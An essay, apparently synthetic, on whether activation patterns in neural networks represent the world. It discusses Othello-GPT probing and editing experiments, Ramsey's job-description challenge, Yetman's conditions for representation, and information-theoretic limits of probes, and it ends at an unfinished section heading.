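# When Does an Activation Pattern Represent the World? Structural and Use-Based Theories of Representation Applied to Neural Networks

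## Activation patterns, probes and a network trained on Othello moves

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else and guides what the system does about it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks often report finding representations, and some call the larger structures these form "world models". The best-known report, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), describes a small network trained only to continue written lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network never received a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. Yet a simple decoder could work out what was on each square from the numbers inside the network partway through its processing, with an error rate of only 1.7%.

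Whether that result justifies talk of a world model depends partly on the network and partly on what "representation" means. This section starts with the experiments because much of the philosophical argument depends on their details.

### What the experimenters measure

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on many examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time to reduce a measure of error. A sequence-prediction network learns to assign a probability to each possible next item, given the items so far. Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this probability as $P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$,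 where a token is one item from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words in a chatbot, and moves in the Othello network.

As the network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an *activation pattern*. The term also covers the set of such lists over many inputs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish activations, which exist only during a particular computation, from weights, which persist and encode what the network has learned. A claim that the network represents the current board position is about activations, since the position changes with every move and the weights do not.

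A *probe* is a small decoder that the experimenter trains separately to predict a known property, such as whether a given square is empty, from an activation pattern. If the probe does well on games outside its training set, the activations carry information about that property. In an *intervention*, the experimenter changes the activations while the network is running and observes the effect on the output.

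*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells a story that illustrates the procedure. Two people play Othello by an open window, calling out their moves, and after some weeks a crow outside starts calling out moves too, nearly all of them legal. The players find two kinds of seeds on the ground outside, laid out in a grid that matches their game. Reading the grid corresponds to probing. Swapping one seed for the other kind and listening for a change in the crow's next call would correspond to an intervention.

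Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, the state that does the representing, from the *content*, what the vehicle stands for and so what would make it accurate or inaccurate. On a street map, the ink is part of the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. In a network, the candidate vehicles are activation patterns, or directions in the space of possible patterns. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that engineers blur this distinction when they use "feature" sometimes for a direction in activation space and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. An experiment can identify a vehicle precisely without establishing what it represents.

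### Training on move lists, then reading the board

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8×8 board, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore alter squares some distance from the new disc, and the disc on a square can change colour many times in one game.

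Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers, each of which produced an activation pattern of 512 numbers for each move in the list. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for every square outside the centre four. The tokens started out arbitrary, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 lies next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games between human players, but they didn't train either version to win.

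The version trained on synthetic games made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time on games outside its training set, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, the experimenters retrained it without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still just 0.02%. Memorised sequences therefore cannot explain the network's accuracy, but this test does not identify what does.

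The experimenters then trained probes for each of the 64 squares to classify it as "black", "white" or "empty". A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$, where $x$ is the activation pattern, $Wx$ gives a weighted sum of the activations for each answer, and the softmax function turns the three sums into probabilities. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, compared with about 27% at best on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which adds one layer of units between the activations and the answer, reduced the error rate to 1.7% at layer seven, but its error rate on the untrained network stayed above 25%.

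The untrained figures are better than one might expect from random weights because even a random network preserves some information about its input, and whether a square is occupied follows directly from the list of moves. The colours are harder because they depend on every capture since the disc was placed. The gap between 25% and 1.7% is the main reason to think that training put something about the board into the activations.

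Information in the activations might still play no part in producing moves, so Li and colleagues went on to edit it. For each test they took a partial game, picked one square and chose a new state for it, giving an altered board $B'$. They then shifted the activations, in small steps, until the probe's reading matched $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

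Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the probe's reading $p_\theta(x)$ and the altered board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The update works like ordinary training, except that it changes the activations and keeps the probe fixed. Editing a single layer once was not enough, because later layers also use unedited activations from earlier in the move list. In one example that the experimenters traced, the next layer restored the original disc. They therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards.

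To score the result, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Across 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network. On another 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The unreachable boards matter most because no game in the training data could have led to them, so the network cannot have been relying on a remembered continuation.

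The experimenters also used the same technique to find which squares affect a given prediction, by changing the decoded state of one square at a time. In the network trained on synthetic games, the squares with a large effect on the chosen move were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares also had an effect, which fits with good players considering more than whether a move is legal.

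### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probe computed the board instead of finding it in the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the activations might hold little more than the history of moves, and a probe that learned the rules during its own training could work out the board from that history. The interventions are evidence against this, as is the nonlinear probe's failure on the untrained network. Success with a simpler probe would be more direct evidence.

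Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear representation of the board in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used the same network, trained on synthetic games, and changed only the probes' labels. The new probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as "black" or "white". With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy.

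| Probe on the synthetic network | Labels | Lowest error at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2022 study | black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, 2022 study | black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Linear, 2023 study | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

The labels matter so much because, leaving aside the occasional forced pass, black moves on odd turns and white on even ones, so "black" means "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns. No single weighted sum of a mine-or-yours signal and an odd-or-even signal can perform that reversal, but a probe with an extra layer can. On this reading, the original nonlinear probe did some computation of its own, but only the small amount needed to translate one set of labels into the other.

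Editing also became simpler, because Nanda and colleagues needed no step-by-step search. They just added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 with no edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. They also warned about "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white, the obvious categories for a person looking at a board, were a poor guide to how this network organises its activations.

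However, they also found that from roughly the thirtieth move onwards, the correct set of legal moves was often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits to the board code still worked at this stage (0.112 errors against 1.988), so the network was still using it. The most likely explanation is that the network has more than one way to find a legal move, including piecemeal rules that do not need the whole board.

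### Replications and re-analyses, 2025–2026

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) replicated the central findings in *MetaOthello*. They trained new networks on ordinary Othello and on variants with different rules, and the mine-or-yours probes and the edits worked again. When one network learned two games at once, a probe trained on one game could edit the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probe. They also scrambled the vocabulary, so that the same square had a different token in each of two otherwise identical games. The probe directions for the two games then looked unrelated (a similarity of about 0.03, where 1 is identical), but a single rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98. Random directions treated the same way reached only 0.68. The board code is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of particular tokens.

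Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) returned to the original network in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Standard linear probes treat the board as 192 separate directions, three for each square. They showed that a smaller set of parts generates those directions: a code for each square, a code for each of the three square states, and a matrix that binds the two together for the current position. A probe built this way matched the 99% accuracy of ordinary linear probes with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Edits based on it brought errors close to zero, even with several squares changed at once. The square codes also lie on a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns are visible, which is relevant to theories that tie representation to shared structure.

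Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, on Othello games. With the full synthetic data, every model's illegal-move rate fell below 0.1%, though it rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. They also found that activations from different models line up closely after a suitable mapping, and they regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than probing. That seems doubtful, since networks trained on the same games might line up either because they all encode the board or because they all encode which moves are legal.

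Other results show limits to these findings. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a smaller Othello network given "myopic" training, which stops the activations at one move from adapting to help with later predictions. The board was much harder to decode from this network, but the network was also worse at the task, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess networks against opposing moves chosen to make the probe misread the board. The probe made more errors, but the networks followed the rules about as well as before, which suggests that what the probe reads is only loosely connected to what the network uses. This contrasts with the Othello result, although the chess experiments manipulated the input, while the Othello experiments edited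 the activations directly.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves. It grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 0.01%, because that figure counted only the top prediction, but it makes the network's command of the rules look less complete. Cao, Hindupur and Ba argue more generally that decoding a position reveals little about whether a network has captured the rules that govern how one position changes into the next.

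### Two uses of "representation" and three questions

Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any activation pattern between input and output. Millière and Buckner note this loose usage, as do Williams and colleagues. It is harmless as shorthand, but it means that every network, trained or not, has representations, so finding one is not a discovery.

For philosophers, calling a state a representation should help explain why the system succeeds or fails when it does. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which naturalistic theories have largely converged: the state carries information about something, and the system uses that information in a way appropriate to that thing. They add that a representation must be capable of being wrong, which requires a theory of what the state is *supposed* to indicate. The Othello probes test the first condition and the edits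 test the second, but neither supplies a standard of error. After an edit, the network predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game, but saying that the edited state misrepresents the board already assumes that the state is about the board.

Three questions therefore need separate answers, and one is whether the state represents anything at all or is just a cause of the output that happens to correlate with the board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) separates the claim that a researcher can recover information about location from a system from the claims that the system itself uses that information and that it uses spatial relations to infer routes. Evidence for the first claim, which is the weakest, is not by itself evidence for the others.

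If the state represents something, it may be the discs on a board, which are the natural candidate, or relations among move tokens, which people find convenient to draw as a board. The second reading is possible because Othello-GPT never encountered discs. The change from "black" to "mine" also shows that two descriptions can fit the same positions while only one matches how the network encodes them.

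Whether this representation of the board amounts to a *model* depends largely on the definition, and Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, observes that there is no agreed one. She borrows a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that runs from a look-up table, through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets in motion), to a full simulator. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), three of the original Othello experimenters, propose a modest standard in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They say a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps its activations onto a simple description of the world. To exclude trivial cases, they count the model as learned only if no equally simple function gets the same description straight from the input. They deliberately do not require the network to be able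 to work out the effects of actions. Othello-GPT seems to pass if the description uses "mine", "yours" and "empty", because a linear probe reads those labels from the activations, whereas the state of the board is not in general a linear function of the list of moves. If a model must also capture how one position leads to the next, as Cao and colleagues hold, then reading the board from the activations, however accurately, is not enough to show that Othello-GPT has one.

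## Ramsey's job-description challenge

Editing Othello-GPT's board code changes its moves, so the code helps cause them. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argued that a state can be a cause, and can correlate with something outside the system, without representing anything. He held that a theorist who calls a state a representation is saying that it does a particular job, and must describe that job. Ramsey called this demand the *job-description challenge*. He applied it to the cognitive science of the time and concluded that neural networks do not meet it.

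### What content has to explain

In the book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey compares representations to the celestial spheres of ancient astronomy. In Ptolemy's system the stars circle the Earth every day, and solid spheres explain why they keep their places relative to one another. Copernicus had the Earth rotate instead, so the stars could stay still and nothing needed to hold them, yet he and others kept the spheres. Ramsey thinks something similar happened to the notion of representation. It helped explain thinking in classical theories of the mind, which treat thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules. Researchers then carried it over to newer theories, including neural network theories, whose explanations rely on other things.

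The argument behind the comparison runs roughly as follows:

1. Something is a representation only if it does a certain kind of job.
2. A theory that posits representations must say what the job is, without assuming a mind inside the system that reads them.
3. A state does that job only if what it stands for helps to explain the system's behaviour, over and above what its causes and effects explain.
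4. If the causes and effects explain everything, the state is a relay or a disposition, and calling it a representation adds nothing.

Ramsey uses driftwood to show why the job matters. If the sea happens to leave driftwood in the shape of a map to a nearby lake, the driftwood represents nothing until somebody uses it as a map. Maps and road signs always have people to use them, but a network has no person inside it. A biologist can describe a gene's job in biochemical terms, but it is not obvious how to describe the jobs people associate with representations, such as informing or standing for something, in terms of voltages or weighted sums.

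Ramsey argues that scientists can't make a theory representational just by defining "representation" as they like. He imagines a theorist who claims that representations cause most diseases, but who uses the word to mean viruses and bacteria. These explain the diseases as infectious agents, so the theory is not really a representational one. Ramsey requires explanatory work "qua representation", which Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, breaks down into three conditions. A mental representation has content that does not depend on anyone's interpretation, it interacts causally with other states, and its content is relevant to how the system works or to the best explanation of how it works. Ramsey's argument relies mostly on the requirement that content be relevant.

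Ramsey offers no definition of his own, because he thinks definitions of representation usually let in too much. The AI pioneer Allen Newell, for example, proposed that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey objects that digestion sometimes takes a cold beer as input, and what happens next depends on what the drinker has already eaten, so the beer would designate the earlier meal. He prefers to look at how a supposed representation works and ask whether people would naturally recognise its role as representational. He admits that this is a judgement call, which seems to me too quick a concession for a test meant to settle disputes, because two people can agree about every connection in a network and still disagree about whether a role is recognisable. He does insist that a state that could not misrepresent would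 not be a representation at all.

### Input-output representations, models, receptors and tacit knowledge

Ramsey sorts the uses of "representation" in cognitive science into four notions, and he accepts two of them.

An *input-output representation* is a value that one component of a computing system passes to another. For example, a calculator that multiplies by repeated addition has a component that adds, which contributes to the multiplication only if its electrical inputs and outputs stand for numbers. Ramsey accepts this notion because, as Grush (2008) explains in a review of *Representation Reconsidered*, one cannot see the component as carrying out a step in the larger task without treating its inputs and outputs as values.

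Ramsey also accepts the *S-representation* ("S" for simulation), which belongs to a model that the system uses in place of the thing modelled. His examples include SOAR and ACT, two computer architectures for simulating human thought, and the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory that people reason with mental models. Relations among the parts of such a model match relations in the world, so operations on the model yield correct conclusions about the world. Sprevak notes that this success would be mysterious if the parts did not stand for anything.

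Ramsey rejects the *receptor* notion, on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Neuroscientists use this notion when they say that a cell in the visual cortex represents edges because it fires when an edge appears. But many states have reliable causes, and by this standard immune responses would represent diseases. The philosopher Fred Dretske had tried to repair the notion by requiring that the system came to use the state *because* it correlates with its cause. Ramsey replies that the firing pin of a gun also passes this test. It moves when someone pulls the trigger, and gunsmiths put it there for that reason, but saying that it represents the trigger adds nothing. In *Tacit representation and its problems*, a later chapter of the book, he concludes that cognitive scientists should abandon the receptor notion and speak of relays instead.

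That chapter also rejects *tacit representation*, the idea that a system's structure embodies what it knows how to do. The supposed representation reliably causes certain behaviour, whereas a receptor is reliably caused by certain conditions. Ramsey's objection is much the same. Everything has dispositions, so on this view even a rock at the top of a slope would embody knowledge of how to roll down.

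*Representation Re-construed* defends the receptor notion of representation by restricting it to systems that people construe as organisms. The restriction explains why scientists ascribe representations to a visual cortex but never to a gun. It helps little with Othello-GPT unless there is some reason to construe a move predictor as an organism.

### The verdict on networks

When Ramsey was writing, researchers mostly justified talk of representation in neural (or "connectionist") networks in two ways. They pointed to units that respond to some feature of the input (receptors) or to connection weights that store what the network has learned (tacit representation). Ramsey rejects both notions, so he concludes that these networks contain no genuine representations. He takes this to show that connectionist theories misdescribe an important part of the systems they are about, but not that the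 theories are false.

On this view, the probes of Othello-GPT may have found only reliable relays. A direction in activation space that tracks whether D5 holds an opponent's disc looks like a receptor for that condition. The edits show that later layers depend on this direction, but that does not show that it represents anything, since a gun also depends on its firing pin without the pin representing anything.

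The philosopher Oron Shagrir replied in *Structural Representations and the Brain* (2012) that networks can contain S-representations by Ramsey's own standard. His main example is the oculomotor integrator, a network of brain cells that converts eye-velocity signals into a lasting signal that holds the eyes in position. In computational models of this network, relations among its stable states match relations among eye positions, and neuroscientists rely on that match to explain how the system works. Grush similarly objects that Ramsey's argument conflates the kind of representation with the kind of system that contains it, although either can vary without the other. For instance, control engineers build emulators, internal models that predict the effects of a movement command, which satisfy Ramsey's account of S-representation even though they are unlike classical symbol systems.

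Sprevak goes further and suggests that even receptors can count as representations if they belong to a larger model. Activity in an edge-detecting cell can serve as a surrogate for an edge when the brain draws conclusions about a scene, and this helps to explain why the conclusions are right. The suggestion depends on separating what makes a state function as a representation from what then fixes its content, a distinction Ward (2026) also draws. A correlation might fix the content even though it cannot, on its own, make the state a representation.

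I find these replies convincing against the general verdict, but they leave the challenge itself standing.

Whether Othello-GPT meets Ramsey's challenge depends on what its board code does. The code might work as a map of the board, or as a set of separate relays, one for each square. Being part of a neural network does not rule out the code meeting the challenge.

The board code could also meet Ramsey's challenge as an input-output representation. If the earlier layers compute the board and the later layers compute the legal moves from it, then the board code is a value that one component passes to another. The edits by Nanda and colleagues fit this account. But they also found that, late in the game, legal moves are often readable before the complete board is, so this division of labour seems to hold for only part of the game.

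Ten years later, in *Must cognition be representational?*, Ramsey (2017) argued against defining cognition as whatever involves representations, partly because the definition encourages "explanatorily vacuous conceptions of representation". If every cognitive process must involve representations by definition, theorists will find some internal state to call a representation. He complains that any state that plays a causal part in the processing now counts as one.

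Machine learning's loose use of "representation" illustrates the point. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, quote an influential 2015 description of deep learning in which each module transforms a representation at one level into a more abstract one at the next, "starting with the raw input". On this usage, even the pixels of a photograph are a representation before the network processes them. Landau and Keren object to this usage only when researchers use it to support claims about how models capture the structure of reality.

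### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts Ramsey's complaint and proposes a more demanding standard. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if:

- R carries information about z (*information*);
- S can exploit that information (*exploitability*);
- exploiting it enables S's robust z-related behaviour (*behaviour*);
- R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour (*role*).

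Information here means mutual information, $I(R,z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$. The entropy $H(R)$ measures the average uncertainty about the value of R, and $H(R \mid z)$ measures how much of that uncertainty remains given the value of z. The information condition requires only that $I(R,z)$ be greater than zero. This is easy to satisfy, so the other conditions are needed to rule out things that carry information but are not representations. A map of Toronto that is useful only for soaking up spilled milk fails the exploitability condition, because nobody can use it in a way that depends on what it shows. The same map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because it plays no role in any ink-related behaviour of its owner.

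According to Yetman, content explains why behaviour is robust, meaning that small changes in the circumstances do not disrupt it. For example, a squirrel can reach a bird feeder under many different conditions. A purely physical explanation would differ for each set of conditions, but a single explanation in terms of the squirrel's goal and its representation of the surrounding space covers them all.

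Ramsey's firing pin seems to meet all four of these conditions. Its movement carries information about the trigger, the gun's firing depends on that movement in the right way, the gun works in rain or heat, and the pin is part of the mechanism. Yetman presents the conditions as jointly sufficient (and takes no position on whether they are necessary), so one counterexample would refute that claim. The best defence is probably that a gun's behaviour is not robust in the relevant sense. The pin works the same way every time, so the causal explanation is already unified and content adds nothing to it. Othello-GPT is more like the squirrel, since the same board code helps to produce legal moves across a vast range of positions. But this defence depends almost entirely on robustness, and Yetman grants that robustness has no universal threshold and varies with the task and the environment.

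### Against the look-up table

Yetman argues mainly against the view that language models are look-up tables, which store inputs alongside suitable outputs and retrieve an output when a matching input arrives. A table could in principle reproduce any finite function that a system computes with representations. But it can return only the outputs stored in it, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

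Yetman cites the Othello-GPT test that withheld a quarter of the game tree, which a table of remembered games would have failed. Yetman also cites a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model had almost certainly never seen these pairings, yet it scored 36%.

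A defender of tables might say that language models retrieve approximately. For example, a translation program could sort words by their letter pairs and translate the unfamiliar "kitty" as *chaton* because it resembles "kitten". Yetman replies that the program is then comparing inputs with stored representations of their features, so this is a version of the representational view. Ramsey would probably regard this reply as an example of the inflation he complains about, since a bank of receptors could sort inputs by their letter pairs.

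The argument also works by elimination, and it is not clear that it eliminates enough alternatives. Yetman says that representation has no other serious competitor once the look-up table fails, but Ramsey's relays and dispositions are a competitor, and they can generalise. Yetman's own example shows this. A driver called Maha has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven, and she arrives. We cannot tell from her arrival whether she used a map, tried every road, or habitually turned right in a town where that happens to lead to the school.

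Yetman concludes that behaviour alone cannot prove that a system has a representation, so researchers have to look inside it. Probes provide evidence about information and exploitability, and interventions provide evidence about behaviour and role. The board probes and edits lead Yetman to hold that Othello-GPT has representations, but Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent the world or only features of text. The case therefore depends much more on the interventions than on the failure of the look-up table.

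### The upside-down map

Many philosophers hold that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure. Yetman thinks this ties representation too closely to success. Suppose a visitor to Toronto has an accurate map but holds it with north pointing south. The visitor will repeatedly get lost because of the map. It would be odd to say the visitor has no map, so a representation can enable robust failure as well as robust success.

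The example works because the failure is systematic. Someone who knows the map and the misalignment can predict where the visitor will end up, so the map's content explains the particular mistakes. Yetman also describes a less persuasive version, in which the visitor makes only half of the right turns the map indicates. If the visitor skips turns at random, a map of another city might produce failure just as reliably, and the content of the Toronto map explains much less.

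A network could be like the visitor with the reversed compass. Suppose someone rewired the last layer of Othello-GPT so that it always gave illegal moves the highest probability. The board code would be intact, and the network would depend on it to rank illegal moves highest so consistently. Yetman's conditions imply that the altered network still represents the board, which seems right. Anyone who ties representation to success would have to appeal to the network's earlier training or deny that the code represents anything after the change.

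Yetman also concludes that a representation need not be capable of misrepresenting, although the philosopher Jacqueline Harding includes this capacity in her criteria. Yetman's example is a map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else incorrectly, which serves a driver well as long as the driver stays on the highways. The example shows that a mostly inaccurate representation can lead to success, but not that something could be a representation without being capable of inaccuracy. Both of Yetman's maps have a standard of accuracy, and the examples rely on it, since one map is accurate and the other mostly is not. Ramsey's requirement that a representation be capable of misrepresenting therefore still stands, and Yetman's conditions do not specify where the standard of accuracy comes from in a network.

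### Doing without a definition

Ramsey and Yetman both assume that being a representation is a special status that only some states have. Pragmatists, also known as deflationists, think science can do without that assumption. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan discusses an adding device whose states carry information about numbers if and only if an interpretation assigns numbers to them, and asks what the assignment contributes to an explanation. According to Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, she answers that representational descriptions are a "gloss". The scientific theory proper describes the computation without them. The gloss helps scientists communicate and connects the mathematics to the ability they want to explain. For Othello-GPT, the theory proper would be about activations and weights, and "it keeps track of the board" would be a helpful way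 to say why the computation yields legal moves.

Richmond recommends asking what the notion of representation allows scientists to do, rather than what representation is. He answers that it lets them use the structure of one domain as a model of another. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of heavenly bodies, contains a pin that moves in a slot. Historians say this part represents an irregularity in the Moon's motion, and in doing so they identify which astronomical relationship to use as a model of how the part moves. Similarly, when neuroscientists say that a brain area represents faces, they use the relation between an object's visible features and its being a face as a model of how the area responds. If the area responds to an electrical socket as if it were a face, they call this a misrepresentation, which marks it as a departure from the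 pattern they mainly want to explain.

Representational talk is still not a matter of taste, because the causal model has to be accurate and the strategy is hardly worth using for some systems. One can describe a Watt governor, which regulates an engine's speed, in terms of what its parts represent, but engineers understand it well without doing so.

If Richmond is right, much of the research on Othello-GPT can continue unchanged. Researchers would be asking whether the board and its rules are a good model of what happens inside the network. "Mine" and "yours" make a better model than "black" and "white", and the late-game results show where a model based on the complete board starts to fail. The complaint by Cao and colleagues that decoding a position reveals little about transitions matters more, because Richmond calls an explanation "thoroughly representational" only if it also models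 the steps between input and output.

On Richmond's view, there is no further fact about whether the network *really* represents a board. Richmond accepts that structures from many different domains can model the same system. If relations among move tokens modelled Othello-GPT as well as a board does, researchers could choose whichever suited their purposes. Saying that the network has a world model would then mean that the world is a good model of the network. That is a substantial empirical claim, but it would not support conclusions that require the network to have states with content, such as that it believes a certain square is occupied.

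Realists, including Ramsey in later work and the philosopher Karen Neander, answer deflationists with a dilemma. If being a representation is a trivial status, deflationism is eliminativism under another name. If the status is substantial, a realist can define it and include whatever features the deflationist thinks important. Richmond replies that the dilemma applies only to accounts of what representation is, and he gives none. He points out that ecologists can truthfully explain a change in fish populations by a loss of trees, even though biologists have no satisfactory definition of a fish or a tree.

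The comparison shows that a science can use a notion successfully without defining it, but not why the notion succeeds in one case and fails in another. A realist will want to know what in Othello-GPT makes the board such a good guide to its behaviour, even in positions that legal play cannot reach. Perhaps relations among its activation patterns match relations among the squares, and later layers rely on that match. Richmond could accept this as a fact about the network's causal structure without seeing a need to define representation by it, while a realist would see it as the kind of fact that meets Ramsey's challenge.

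## What a successful probe shows

Most claims that a network represents something start with a probe that predicts that thing well from its activations. Such a probe is evidence for Yetman's information condition. We can use information theory to calculate how much information the activations must carry, and to show that little follows from their carrying it.

### From a probe's loss to bits of information

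Let $Z$ be a property that varies from input to input, such as the state of one Othello square, and let $h$ be the activation pattern. Its entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, is:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

Mutual information, as in Yetman's condition, is the part of this uncertainty that the activations remove:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

It is zero if the activations are statistically independent of the property, and it equals $H(Z)$ if they always settle it.

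Nobody can calculate $H(Z \mid h)$ directly for a real network, since that would take the true probability of every answer given every activation pattern. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how a probe gets round the problem. The probe gives each possible answer a probability $q(z \mid h)$. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log_2 q(z \mid h)$ for the correct answer, so the loss is small when the probe is confident and right. The loss splits into two parts:

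$$\text{loss} = H(Z \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h)\big)\big]$$

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the loss is at least as large as $H(Z \mid h)$. Therefore:

$$I(Z;h) \ge H(Z) - \text{loss}$$

Suppose a square is equally likely to be "mine", "yours" or "empty", so its entropy is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. If a probe predicts the square with a loss of 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 1.485 of those 1.585 bits. The Othello studies report error rates instead of losses, but Fano's inequality gives a similar bound. With three equally likely states, an error rate of 1.7% leaves at most about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the square.

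A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in the activations. A loss of 1 bit would guarantee at least 0.585 bits, but the activations might carry far more than that probe can extract. The poor performance of linear probes in the first Othello study therefore did not show that information about the board was missing.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the bound to test whether a set of activations carries information about a property. It does if some probe trained on it has an average loss below a chosen threshold on held-out inputs. She attributes the information to the whole set, across many inputs. A single activation pattern doesn't vary, so its mutual information with anything is zero.

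A probe must be tested on held-out inputs because it can fit even random targets perfectly when it has few enough training examples. Suppose an experimenter records $n$ activation patterns of $d$ numbers each and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $A$. If the rows are linearly independent, which is possible only when $n \le d$, then $Aw = y$ has a solution for every list of targets $y$. Othello-GPT's activation patterns contain 512 numbers, so a linear probe could perfectly fit the results of 512 coin tosses, one for each of 512 linearly independent patterns. It would predict the tosses for new positions correctly only half the time. A low training loss is therefore no evidence until the number of examples is much larger than the number of dimensions, and even then the probe should be judged by its loss on held-out inputs.

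### The input already carries the information

A network computes its activations $h$ from its input $s$, so by the data-processing inequality, the activations cannot contain more information about the world state $Z$ than the input does: $I(Z;h) \le I(Z;s)$. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so the input already contains all $H(Z)$ bits of information about it.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT, a widely used language model, carries exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, provided no two sentences produce the same activations. They conclude that even a perfect probe would reveal only facts about language, not about BERT.

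Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong quantity. An encrypted document and the plain text carry the same mutual information with the document's topic, yet without the key only the plain text is any use. They prefer a measure of *usable* information, which depends on a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted probes, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is then the loss of the best probe in the family:

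$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Z \mid h)\big]$$

Usable information is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h)$. Unlike mutual information, it can grow as a system processes its input, just as decrypting a document makes its topic easier to find.

In the Othello case, training put information about the board that the moves already contained into a form that a weighted sum can extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction would be worth measuring, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. They recommend the most powerful probe available because they want to know how much information is present, but a restricted probe is better for finding out how easy that information is to extract.

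Hewitt and colleagues also propose a way to subtract what a simple baseline already provides. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the activations, and compare the two. This way, they found that two language models retain information about parts of speech, beyond what can be inferred from the word itself, into deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. In Othello, the natural baseline would be the list of occupied squares, which follows trivially from the moves. The activations add the colour of each disc.

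Even usable information does not always come from training. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) reports experiments on small networks given artificial data from two classes. Linear probes separated the classes perfectly both before training, when the weights were random, and afterward. A wide layer can spread its inputs out enough for a linear probe to succeed whatever the weights are, so a probe's score means little unless it is compared with the same probe's score on an untrained network.

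### When the probe does the work

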